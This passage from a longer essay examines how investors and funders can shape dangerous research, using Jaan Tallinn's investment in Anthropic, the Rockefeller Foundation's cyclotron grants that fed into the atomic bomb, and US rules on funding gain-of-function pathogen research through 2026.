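Tallinn publicly expressed doubts about his investments well before this exchange. In April 2023, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care". He had by then put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He said that "Plan A failed" because people at AI companies were privately concerned but publicly avoided doing anything about it. Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had just declined to sign an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, that called for a six-month pause.

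He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He liked having a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up everyone's work. He thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

Three years later, on the podcast Manifold in late April 2026, Tallinn gave an example of what proliferation had done. He recalled that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had for a while planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. Tallinn said this stopped being possible once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and others, existed, with talent and ideas moving among them and no company far ahead. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before he invested in Anthropic. If his account is right, his investment in Anthropic helped in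 a small way to defeat Hassabis's plan.

### Endorsement and recruits

The critic replied to Tallinn that the early investors supplied more than money. When someone known for worrying about AI invests in a laboratory, other people may reasonably infer that the laboratory is acceptable, and the investor may later find it awkward to criticise it in public. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to signal approval and expected that owning a stake would bias him.

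Tallinn said that the question of approval had given him pause too. He thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that pointing to sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. On Manifold he said that capable AI researchers understand that the technology could get out of hand, so a leader who admits this has more legitimacy with them and can pay them less than one who dismisses it. He cited Mark Zuckerberg's spending on researchers for Meta as some evidence. A worried investor's backing probably helps in the same way, and recruits may trust it more than a chief executive's own assurances.

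Staff have moved along these lines. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's models, a decision he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. This does not show that anyone's investment caused his move, and work on a model's character may do more for safety than for the speed of AI development. Other recruits worked on making models more capable. In the dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, even a defender of the grant thought the people who went to work there mattered far more than the money.

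If the patron's endorsement brings in staff who save the venture *s* months, the estimated acceleration becomes *w*[*pd* + (1 − *p*)*L* + *s*]. Saving three months would raise the acceleration in the original example from 0.54 to 1.14 months. The probability *p* does not reduce *s*, because an ordinary investor can replace the patron's money but not the patron's reputation. Funding the venture publicly may therefore speed up the work even when the money itself makes no difference.

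The critic suggested that investors with doubts publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of applying could read them. This seems an easy precaution. It would weaken the endorsement that investing implies without reducing the investor's stake, and would give the investor something to hold the company to later.

A company can also lose goodwill. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners signed a statement against Anthropic just before its shares began trading, and Nolan describes a company losing allies that helped build it. But people who withdraw their approval in 2026 cannot undo the recruitment it brought in 2021.

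### Why replaceable money buys little influence

If Tallinn's defence is right, it limits both the harm his money could have done and the conditions he could have set. A founder who can raise the same sum elsewhere in a month will refuse any condition, such as a promise to hold back a profitable model, that would hurt the company more than a month's delay and the work of finding another investor.

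Suppose that the patron's chance of changing the developer's conduct is half of 1 − *p*, so that it falls to zero as replacement becomes certain. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, a patron with a *p* of 0.9 has a 5% chance of influence but needs 11% for the good to outweigh the harm. At a *p* of 0.5, the patron has a 25% chance and needs 22%. The investment does net good only when *p* is below about 0.64, which means the patron must be *harder* to replace. If the chance of influence is only three-tenths of 1 − *p*, the investment does net harm at every value of *p*. A patron therefore can't assume that easily replaced money is harmless, because it still saves the founder a couple of months and may bring the patron no influence.

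Tallinn's own account of his influence is modest. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* says one of his motives was to have "a seat at the table" at organisations that might take on too much risk. He declined a board seat at Anthropic, which he thought would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and argued for a safety researcher, Luke Muehlhauser, to join the board instead. By 2026 he was telling Manifold that individual stakeholders had less and less voice as the company grew, and that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He called Anthropic's recent delay in releasing Mythos, its most capable model, a serious counterexample to the view that companies will not restrain themselves. When asked whether he had played a part in the delay, he said not directly, so although it may count in Anthropic's favour, it does little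 to support the case for his investment.

A patron can do little harm and still have real influence if the developer could easily replace the patron's money but not something else the patron brings. Tallinn had the impression that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. If so, they had a reason to prefer him to an investor offering the same amount, and he could have asked for concessions up to the value they placed on that preference. A patron can use its reputation in the same way, by making a public endorsement depend on the developer's conduct, although the endorsement may attract recruits who speed up the work.

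Early on, a developer may be short of money and too far behind to affect the field. A low *p* then gives the patron a strong position, and a low *w* keeps the acceleration small. But *w* may rise as the company grows, while a patron's influence tends to shrink with its share. The patron has to secure lasting influence, such as through a binding rule, before the company can do without the patron's money.

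### Paying for a change in conduct

A patron can also buy influence by accepting a worse deal than other investors would. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), by the economists Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, shows when this works. They assume that profit-seeking investors will supply any amount of money at the market rate of return, which corresponds to a *p* of 1 and a *d* of zero. Even then, they find, a socially responsible fund can change what a company produces.

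In the model, an entrepreneur chooses between a clean and a dirty technology and decides how much to produce. The dirty technology is more profitable but does more harm to other people. The entrepreneur may slack off if outsiders take too much of the proceeds, so investors will provide money only up to a limit. If all the investors care only about returns, the entrepreneur chooses the dirty technology.

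The central condition is easiest to see in a simplified case where the company's size is fixed. Suppose dirty production earns $100 million and does $90 million of harm, while clean production earns $80 million and does $30 million of harm. Switching costs the entrepreneur $20 million and spares everyone else $60 million of harm. A fund that cares fully about the harm should be willing to pay up to $60 million for the switch, and the entrepreneur will accept anything over $20 million. A fund that insists on a market return can offer the entrepreneur nothing that other investors can't.

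The fund must also compare the harm with what would have happened without its investment. If it counts only the harm done by companies it owns, buying the company and making it clean adds $30 million of harm to its accounts, while staying away adds none, so it stays away and the company remains dirty. Oehmke and Opp therefore require the fund to give up some return to reduce harm below what it would have been without the investment. When such a fund has limited money, they rank investments partly by the harm avoided, which can favour a company that still does a lot of damage over one that would have been clean anyway.

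This ranking is awkward for patrons who choose a developer because they already trust it. If Anthropic's founders would have been just as careful with anyone's money, a safety-minded investor could change little about their conduct. It is also unclear whether the first investors accepted a worse deal. If Tallinn is right that the company might have got a better valuation elsewhere, the founders gave up something to have him as an investor. The model also requires a contract that distinguishes clean production from dirty. Investors can write one for a factory's emissions more easily than for how carefully a laboratory trains its AI.

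In Oehmke and Opp's model, when a company is short of capital, the fund does best by letting it expand on condition that it produces cleanly. The entrepreneur gives up profit on each unit but makes more units. The basic model has a single company and no race. In AI, rewarding a careful developer with extra scale may also push its rivals to hurry, and the patron would then make one developer safer while speeding up the field.

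A patron could instead pay for restraint directly, for example by accepting a lower return in exchange for a delayed release. Patrons can afford this only while the company is small. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, so making up for a loss of even 1% of its value would cost more than $10 billion.

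## A grant without conditions: the Rockefeller Foundation and the atomic bomb

In the spring of 1940, Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted more than a million dollars for a machine. Hardly anyone but the Rockefeller Foundation would have given him that much, so the foundation could have asked for a good deal in return. But it set no limits on how he might use the machine, because nobody there seems to have had a dangerous use in mind. A little over two years later, the machine's magnet was separating uranium for an atomic bomb.

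### The machine and its magnet

Lawrence's invention, the cyclotron, speeds up ions (electrically charged atoms) by giving them many small pushes. The ions travel in an evacuated tank between the poles of an electromagnet, which bends their path into a circle. On each lap they cross a gap between two electrodes, and the voltage alternates so that the electrode ahead always attracts them. They gain speed at each crossing and spiral outward. The laps get longer, but the ions speed up in proportion, so every lap takes the same time and the voltage can alternate at a fixed rate. At the edge the ions strike a target, and physicists study the fragments.

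The magnet can also sort ions by weight. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* gives a formula relating an ion's energy *E* to the radius *R* of its path. Rearranged, it is

*R* = (*c*/*eH*)√(2*mE*),

where *m* is the ion's mass, *e* its charge, *H* the strength of the magnetic field and *c* a constant. If all the ions have the same charge and energy, the heavier ones swing wider.

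Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily enough for a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so chemists can't easily separate the two. In a magnetic field, however, a uranium-238 ion follows a path about 0.6% wider. After a half circle of one-metre radius, the two beams are about 13 millimetres apart, and an operator can catch each in its own container. A small magnet separates only a minute amount. Lawrence hoped to fit up to ten separators into the magnet of his new machine, whose poles were 184 inches (4.7 metres) across.

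### More than a million dollars

In 1938 and 1939 the foundation gave the university $80,000 to build and run a 60-inch cyclotron, then the largest in the world. On 3 April 1940 its trustees voted $1,150,000 for a 184-inch cyclotron. This was about twice what Lawrence had solicited for his earlier machines since 1931, which the American Institute of Physics' *The Rad Lab* puts at $550,000 in expenses and equipment. The foundation moved exactly $1,150,000 out of its endowment in 1940 to supplement its income, according to its *Annual Report 1940* (1940).

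Some histories give a larger sum. Preuss, in *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril*, writes that the foundation agreed to pay $1.4 million, but that was the whole building fund. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory breaks it down into $1,150,000 from the foundation, $50,000 from the Research Corporation, $25,000 from the John and Mary Markle Foundation and a $175,000 guarantee from the university. The Rockefeller Archive Center, in its survey of the foundation's physics grants, reports that more than $3 million went to a 200-inch cyclotron in 1939. No such machine existed, and the size seems to have been confused with that of the 200-inch telescope on Mount Palomar, which another Rockefeller board paid for.

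The foundation's officers had helped to plan the project since October 1939. On 29 March 1940, five days before the vote, Lawrence discussed the machine at Berkeley with a group that included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the brothers Arthur and Karl Compton. A photograph in the Department of Energy's *Berkeley Meeting* shows these men together. Bush and Conant would soon run the government's wartime research. The foundation's list of members for 1940 includes Karl Compton and Robert Sproul, the president of the university that received the grant.

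None of this shows that anyone wanted a bomb. Preuss quotes Bush as still "puzzled as to what, if anything, ought to be done" about fission in May 1940. Raymond Fosdick, the foundation's president, argued publicly for the cyclotron in his review of the year. He mentioned radioactive tracers for biology and beams that might treat disease, but said the real case was discovery, since the nucleus was the one part of the universe physicists could not yet explore.

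Fosdick did worry about science in general. His review moves directly from the cyclotron to an essay called "Science and the Moral Order", in which he asks whether a world like this one needs bigger telescopes and cyclotrons. He wrote that the German dye industry had produced both a lifesaving drug and mustard gas, and that "the possibility of misuse is not an argument for no use at all". He probably had this worry by 1928, judging by the title of the book he published that year, *The Old Savage in the New Civilization*.

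His answer is correct, but it would justify almost any grant. If every discovery can be misused, the risk of misuse gives a patron no reason to treat a telescope differently from a machine that can separate uranium isotopes.

### A vote without a reason

During 1941 Lawrence turned to the uranium problem. According to Atomic Archive, Bush made him an adviser to the chairman of the government's Uranium Committee, and federal money for plutonium research soon reached Berkeley. Lawrence also converted his 37-inch cyclotron into a separator, which yielded a few micrograms of uranium-235 on 6 December. Two weeks later the government gave his laboratory $400,000 to investigate the method.

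Around the same time, Lawrence asked Warren Weaver, the foundation's director for the natural sciences, for $60,000 to finish the big magnet faster. When he began to explain why, Weaver stopped him. In interviews recorded in 1961 and quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver recalled telling Lawrence that he already knew the reason, and that if Lawrence kept quiet, Weaver would hold no secret information and would be "under no handicaps". Because nobody had told him officially, Weaver felt free to tell Fosdick what he had guessed. Both men thought the foundation had to pay, but they could not tell the trustees why, and the trustees took their word for it. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the foundation's paper on the grant to 16 January 1942.

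Weaver's trick solved his problem with secrecy but left him acting on a guess he couldn't check. He could not ask Lawrence how likely the method was to work, or whether the government would cover the $60,000 if the foundation refused. The trustees, who were responsible for the money, knew less than he did. Because nobody would name the purpose of the grant, they could not set conditions on how that purpose was pursued. They could only approve the grant or reject it.

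The trustees might well have approved the grant with full knowledge. The United States had been at war for less than six weeks, and Karl Compton, whose brother had led a review of the uranium programme in 1941, may have guessed the purpose. But because the board did not know it was paying towards a bomb, it had no occasion to ask Lawrence to come back if the reasons for building one changed.

The public did not learn of the war work either. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1942* (1942) explains the $60,000 as the cost of working three eight-hour shifts on an unfinished cyclotron. In fact, the builders had stopped work on the rest of the cyclotron and were rushing to finish only the magnet. The next entry lists $13,920 for Washington University in St Louis, so that its cyclotron could supply the radioactive isotopes that researchers used to get from Berkeley, where "other demands"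 now took up the machines. The foundation was thus paying to speed up Berkeley's war work and also to have St Louis take over the civilian work that Berkeley had dropped.

Fosdick later gave a different account in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1945* (1945), where he described the foundation's part in the bomb as "unwitting" and wrote that no one was thinking of a bomb when it made its various grants. That seems true of the grants up to 1940, but if Weaver's account is right, it is false of the $60,000 grant. Weaver's account calls for some caution, because he was recalling a conversation from almost twenty years earlier and it makes a good story. Still, unlike Fosdick's, it explains why a foundation would pay for round-the-clock work on a physics instrument a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

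### What the foundation could still control

Lawrence's staff first switched on the magnet in May 1942. According to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a pilot plant used it that summer to separate the first significant amounts of uranium-235, though Preuss writes that the separators did not work reliably until the end of the year. By then General Leslie Groves was in charge of all work on the bomb. In the spring of 1943 Lawrence and his staff went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to help start up a full-scale separation plant. His laboratory grew to 1,200 people.

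The foundation could not influence any of this. It had no further instalment to withhold and no seat on a body that made decisions about the magnet, and secrecy kept it from learning what the magnet was for. The government became a far larger patron of the same laboratory, whose director wanted the work, so it did not need to seize anything or break a promise to the foundation. Szilard had also lost his influence once the government paid.

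Better terms in 1940 would probably not have changed much. Suppose the foundation had required the university to return the $1,150,000 if anyone used the magnet for a weapon. The government could have covered the refund with less than a thousandth of the roughly $2 billion it spent on the bomb. It would hardly have accepted a flat ban on military use in wartime, whatever the university had signed. A duty to notify the foundation of any change of purpose would have conflicted with secrecy, but it might at least have forced somebody to refuse openly to give notice, and the trustees would then have known there was something to discuss.

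After the war the foundation could not have regained its old position at Berkeley. Groves contributed $170,000 towards finishing the cyclotron, which produced its first beam in November 1946. In 1944 Lawrence had expected his laboratory to return to a budget of about $85,000 a year. By May 1945 he was planning for $1 million, and by December for three times that, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Cold War Science*. The foundation's grants for all the natural sciences totaled just under $2 million in 1945.

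### Would there have been no bomb?

Fosdick wrote to Weaver in September 1945 that Lawrence had told him there would have been no atomic bomb without the foundation. Lawrence meant this as thanks. He had been more careful in a letter to Weaver a month earlier, saying that the great magnet had made it seem possible to separate enough uranium "in time to be of value in this war".

The careful version has some support. Groves treated magnetic separation as the main way to obtain uranium-235, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima used uranium. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *University of California, Berkeley* lists magnetic separation as one of four methods under consideration, and Lawrence himself advised Groves to pursue the others. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which came from reactors at Hanford in Washington State and did not depend on the 184-inch magnet. The army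 had tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. Without the magnet, the United States would very likely still have had a bomb in the summer of 1945.

The plutonium bomb was connected to the foundation, though. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium with the 60-inch cyclotron, which the foundation's $80,000 had helped to build and run, and for a time that machine was the only source of the element. About 35 cyclotrons were operating around the world by 1940, so another laboratory would probably have found plutonium before long. No one knows how much later that would have been, but even a six-month delay in 1941 might have mattered.

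Rockefeller money had also trained many of the people who built the bomb. Fosdick counted 23 leaders of the project who had held Rockefeller fellowships, among them Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Lawrence. He listed Niels Bohr and Harold Urey separately, as scientists whose research the foundation had supported. The Rockefeller Archive Center also gives a total of 23 but includes Bohr.

This number is weak evidence for Lawrence's claim. Rockefeller boards had supported promising physicists in many countries, and their fellowship records include a file on Werner Heisenberg, who became a leading figure in the German uranium project. The foundation had also supported the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in Berlin, whose institute worked on uranium during the war. Germany and the United States both had physicists with Rockefeller support, but only the United States spent $2 billion on the bomb.

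The foundation's three cyclotron grants totaled $1,290,000, about 0.06% of that sum. This share understates their importance, because early funding can prevent delays that more money can't make up later. Builders worked on the 184-inch magnet from August 1940 to May 1942. If the foundation had refused in 1940, Lawrence would probably have had no giant magnet under construction when the United States entered the war, and developing his method might have taken many months longer.

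The $60,000 probably saved much less time. If the crews would otherwise have worked one shift a day, and if labour was the only constraint, the work done in the four months from January to May would have taken twelve, so the grant saved eight months at most. But the government had just given the laboratory $400,000, so it would almost certainly have replaced the foundation's money, perhaps within weeks.

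The foundation therefore had most of its effect in 1940, when it was not thinking about a bomb, and very little in 1942, when two of its officers were. It also had less bargaining power by the time Weaver understood what the magnet was for, because Lawrence then had a much richer patron.

### The letters of 1945

Fosdick wrote to Weaver on 29 August 1945, less than three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki. He took no pride in the foundation's part in the bomb and admitted that his conscience was "deeply troubled". He objected above all to the use of the weapon. He wrote that the United States, by dropping it, had given it "our moral sanction" and had "made it respectable".

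Weaver replied on 10 September. He thought some country was bound to build the bomb, so the only question was which would do so first. He was less sure that the United States should have used it, but he preferred to ask what he called practical questions: whether the bomb had shortened the war, whether it had saved American and Japanese lives, and whether it would compel the world to organise itself peacefully. He thought there was a better than even chance that the answer to all three was yes.

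That claim requires more confidence than it seems to. If the three answers were independent, each would need about an 80% chance of being yes for the chance of all three to reach one half. The first two are closely linked, so the required probability is somewhat lower, but the third was always the least likely to be yes, and the arms race that followed is strong evidence that it wasn't.

The two men were also partly answering different questions. Fosdick was troubled most by whether the United States should have dropped a bomb on a city. Weaver's claim that someone would have built one does not answer that, even if he was right. His claim also does not show that the foundation had to help. If others were certain to supply the money, refusing the $60,000 would not have delayed the work much, but it would not have harmed the war effort much either.

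Thomas Appleget, a vice-president, wrote to Fosdick two days after Weaver. He suggested that the foundation had supported science all over the world for so long that it was perhaps bound to have some part in the bomb, but he did not think this excused the foundation. "Now we share in the awful responsibility for the future use of atomic energy", he wrote. Appleget thought the foundation's duty lay in what it did next, so he did not need to decide whether the original grants had been mistakes.

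In public, Fosdick changed his argument less than his letters might suggest. In his review for 1945, he again used the example of the dye industry and argued that people usually cannot tell the good in research from the evil at the start. He concluded that they should try to stop war rather than curb science. This is a fair defence of the 1940 grant, but not of the $60,000, because by then Weaver could tell the difference well enough to stop Lawrence in mid-explanation.

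### Paying for peace

The foundation's later grants followed from that conclusion. In 1945 it gave $25,000 for conferences on the social implications of the atomic bomb, less than half of what it had spent to speed up work on the magnet. It gave $300,000 to help young social scientists resume careers interrupted by the war, and this grant had led to 112 appointments by the time of the annual report. Columbia University received $250,000 for an institute to train American specialists on Russia. Other grants paid for studies of public opinion about the bomb and of the commercial uses of atomic power. The social sciences received about $1.9 million that year, half of which went to international relations.

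The foundation was already moving toward the social sciences before the bomb, though the Rockefeller Archive Center presents the bomb as the cause of the shift. In 1940, the year of the big cyclotron grant, the foundation spent about $1.5 million on the social sciences, and eight of its 22 grants in the field were mainly for international relations. In 1945 it still gave slightly more to the natural sciences than to the social sciences, but between 1946 and 1951 the social sciences received more than any other division.

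## Conditions on grants for pandemic research

The Rockefeller Foundation set no limits on Lawrence's magnet because it had no particular danger in mind. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, funded influenza research because it feared specific dangers from the virus. It was also well placed to set terms, since it could refuse a grant, stop one partway or cut off a university's other grants, and few virologists could easily have replaced its money. Even so, the US government has rewritten its terms for this research several times since 2012, and in late 2026 it was still working out how to apply the latest version.

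### What the funders wanted to know

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has devastated poultry flocks but rarely infects people. In *Dangerous flu virus research a risk worth taking*, Fauci, Nabel and Collins warned that most human infections are fatal, and that the toll could be unprecedented if the virus began to spread among people as easily as seasonal flu. Francis Collins was then NIH's director, and Anthony Fauci ran its institute for infectious diseases.

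Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily between people. It had infected people since 1997 without starting a pandemic, and some virologists suspected that it never would. Laboratory experiments could test this. If they showed that the virus could change in this way, they might also show which mutations health agencies should look for in samples from poultry, so that they could cull birds or order vaccine early. This is the defensive argument for funding the work. The risk is unusually clear, since a laboratory might end up holding a virus that could start a pandemic, and a published paper might help someone else make it.

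The Gates Foundation had a similar aim. In October 2009 it committed $9,253,516 over 73 months "for high-throughput analysis of avian influenza variants for pandemic potential", according to *University of Wisconsin* (2009), an entry in its grants database. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the project. The university's announcement, *UW-Madison receives $9.5 million Gates Foundation grant* (Banak, 2009), gives a slightly larger sum over five years and describes the aim as finding mutations that would serve as early warnings. Two years earlier, the foundation had given the university $1,291,332 for systems to screen influenza proteins, according to another database entry, *University of Wisconsin* (2007).

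The McCullough Foundation, whose leader has promoted unproven COVID-19 treatments, later claimed that Gates money had paid to make H5N1 spread efficiently in mammals. PolitiFact rejected the claim and quoted the university's description of the grant. A grant's stated purpose is good evidence of what the patron hoped to learn, but weaker evidence of which experiments the money funded. The public entry for the grant lists no prohibited work, though the grant agreement may have prohibited some.

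### Two papers and a board that could only advise

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups announced that they had made H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka led one group, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led the other.

NIH consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, only when the papers were ready to print. In December the board recommended that the journals withhold key details because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, notes that this advice was not binding. NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

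In *The ultimate biological threat* (2012), D. A. Henderson, who had directed the campaign that eradicated smallpox, argued against publication. He considered H5N1 a potential hazard "far more serious than any we have ever known". The World Health Organization warned on 30 December that the research could undermine a new international framework for pandemic preparedness, under which countries shared flu samples and expected to benefit from what laboratories learned (National Academies, *Official Statements*).

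In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which no funder had ordered. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted until January 2013.

Meanwhile, the board changed its mind after reviewing revised manuscripts at the end of March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further review. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, one reason was new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, but the board did not elaborate. Outsiders therefore could not judge the main benefit NIH had paid for.

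Collins accepted the advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reports that the Dutch government was still holding up Fouchier's paper under its export-control laws. The government cleared it later that month, and both papers were published by the end of June.

NIH had paid for the work, but by 2011 journal reviewers had already read the results, so NIH could do little more than make requests about publication, whereas the Dutch government had a law it could enforce. A patron that wants a say over publication has to include that condition in the grant.

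### The rules from 2014 to 2026

The White House issued a first policy on reviewing such research the day before the board's reversal. Stricter terms followed for "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Sanction | Projects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | NIH, which could grant exemptions | No new money | 21 halted, ten later exempted |
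| Review framework, December 2017 | Work expected to enhance a pathogen likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal | Funding agency, after advice from a health department committee | Refusal or extra grant terms | Three reviewed in about four years |
| Policy of May 2024 | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Researcher and institution first, then the agency, with department review of the riskiest work | Loss of current or future funding | Few if any; overtaken a day before its start date |
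| Executive order, May 2025 | Seven broad outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow | NIH leadership, under White House guidance | Suspension or termination, and up to five years' ineligibility | More than 40 suspended by July 2025, 172 more flagged |
| Policy of July 2026 | Much the same outcomes | Funding agency, on the advice of a single review body | Up to five years' ineligibility and possible legal penalties | Work flagged under the order still paused |

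The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one that exposed staff to anthrax. The government stopped new funding and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Collins still defended the studies, saying in The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that they helped officials assess the pandemic potential of new pathogens. NIH exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, so nearly half of the halted projects had permission to resume before the pause ended.

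The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the framework that replaced the funding pause as an extra layer of review before the final funding decision. Under this framework, the government approved new influenza work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. The public learned of the approvals from journalists in 2019, and the government had not published the reviews or the reviewers' names.

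COVID-19 and concern about American-funded research in Wuhan led to the 2024 policy, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy covered more experiments than the 2017 framework, though fewer than officials had proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for tighter rules, gave the new rules an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

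Universities spent a year preparing for that policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Until then, agencies were to cut off dangerous work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. The deadline passed in early September 2025, and Reason (2025) noted later that month that no policy had appeared. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

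The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Work that might qualify as dangerous can go ahead only after review. The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal qualifies as dangerous. If it might, an internal panel of at least five experts helps the researcher assess the risks and plan safeguards. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

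The policy also makes each recipient's compliance material to the government's decision to pay. This wording invokes the False Claims Act, under which a recipient that lied to get federal money can owe triple damages, and an employee who knows of the lie can sue on the government's behalf. The Hardts could not get a court to consider the restrictions they had placed on the Vitae Foundation, but NIH may now be able to rely on its grantees' employees to sue.

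Little of this was in operation by late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to send their guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps all work flagged under the 2025 order on hold until the agency sets its own requirements.

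### A funder judging its own grants

Under the 2017 framework, the health department's committee saw only the projects that a funding agency referred to it. For most of this research, that agency was the institute directed by Fauci, who had publicly called the risk worth taking. A programme officer who referred a grant would be inviting outsiders to question something the institute wanted to fund. Three referrals in about four years could mean that little of the research was dangerous, or that the institute seldom looked for danger. Outsiders could not tell which, because they could not see the projects it had not referred.

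The 2025 suspensions went wrong in a different way, if the critics are right. NIH's leaders asked the institute to list every project that might fall under the order. Staff drew up the list, then removed the projects they judged not to be really dangerous. The agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, restored the full list. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had made that judgement "inappropriately". Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, replied that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. An outside body could have checked either decision, since staff with a stake in the research might well list too few projects and officials with a political deadline might list too many.

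The new review body is only partly independent. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and its recommendation goes back to the agency that wants to fund the project. But it must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers declared no danger, which nobody outside the funding agency could do under the 2017 framework. A researcher who wrongly declares no danger therefore faces at most a one-in-four chance of a random check each year. Because the penalty is a five-year ban, even that chance may deter some people, but it does nothing about a researcher who honestly misjudges the risk.

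### Definitions that miss, and definitions that catch too much

The 2017 definition required a pathogen to be both very contagious and very lethal. COVID-19 kills only a small share of the people it infects, but it did enormous damage because it spread so widely. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the biosecurity board therefore proposed reviewing work on pathogens with lower death rates too. A funder applying the 2017 wording strictly could have let through work on a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

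By Treatment Action Group's count, at least 22 of the first 40-odd awards suspended under the 2025 order concerned tuberculosis, and 12 of those came under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. The group argues that most of these studies used standard methods to learn how the bacterium already resists antibiotics. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* likewise objects that the suspended research was already under close scrutiny. The society represents researchers, who have an interest in keeping their grants, but Treatment Action Group represents patients. It is hard to see why tuberculosis should make up about half of a list meant to prevent engineered pandemics.

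The 2026 policy keeps the seven broad outcomes and relies on a second test, whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers are supposed to weigh the benefits of new treatments and vaccines against those consequences. The flat ban therefore depends on judgement, and two panels could easily disagree. Lipsitch made the same complaint in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

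### The EcoHealth subgrant

Grant conditions weaken further when a grantee passes money on. From 2014 NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH had to decide whether its own funding pause covered the project. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this kind of research, drew on released government emails for *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. It reports that an informal committee of NIH scientists discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions it had not checked. NIH let the work continue on condition that EcoHealth stop and notify it immediately if a result crossed a threshold that EcoHealth itself had proposed.

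In 2021 NIH told Congress that one result had crossed the threshold and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. EcoHealth filed its fifth annual report nearly two years late, and in January 2023 the health department's inspector general criticised NIH for not following up promptly on the missing report. When NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory records, EcoHealth could not obtain them. In 2023 the department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five. These reporting failures do not settle how COVID-19 began, which remains disputed.

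NIH's agreement was with EcoHealth, so it could not make the institute answer, though it could punish EcoHealth when the institute did not. Its strongest sanction came more than a decade after the first award. A simpler grant condition would have required the institute to deposit its records with NIH every few months and made each payment depend on the last deposit. NIH would then have held most of the records before anyone had a reason to withhold them.

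The 2026 policy forbids agencies from funding life sciences research in countries of concern. It also requires applicants to name their foreign collaborators. The ban removes the risk that federal money pays for hidden work in those countries, but NIH also loses whatever it could learn about that work by funding it.

### Money the rules do not reach

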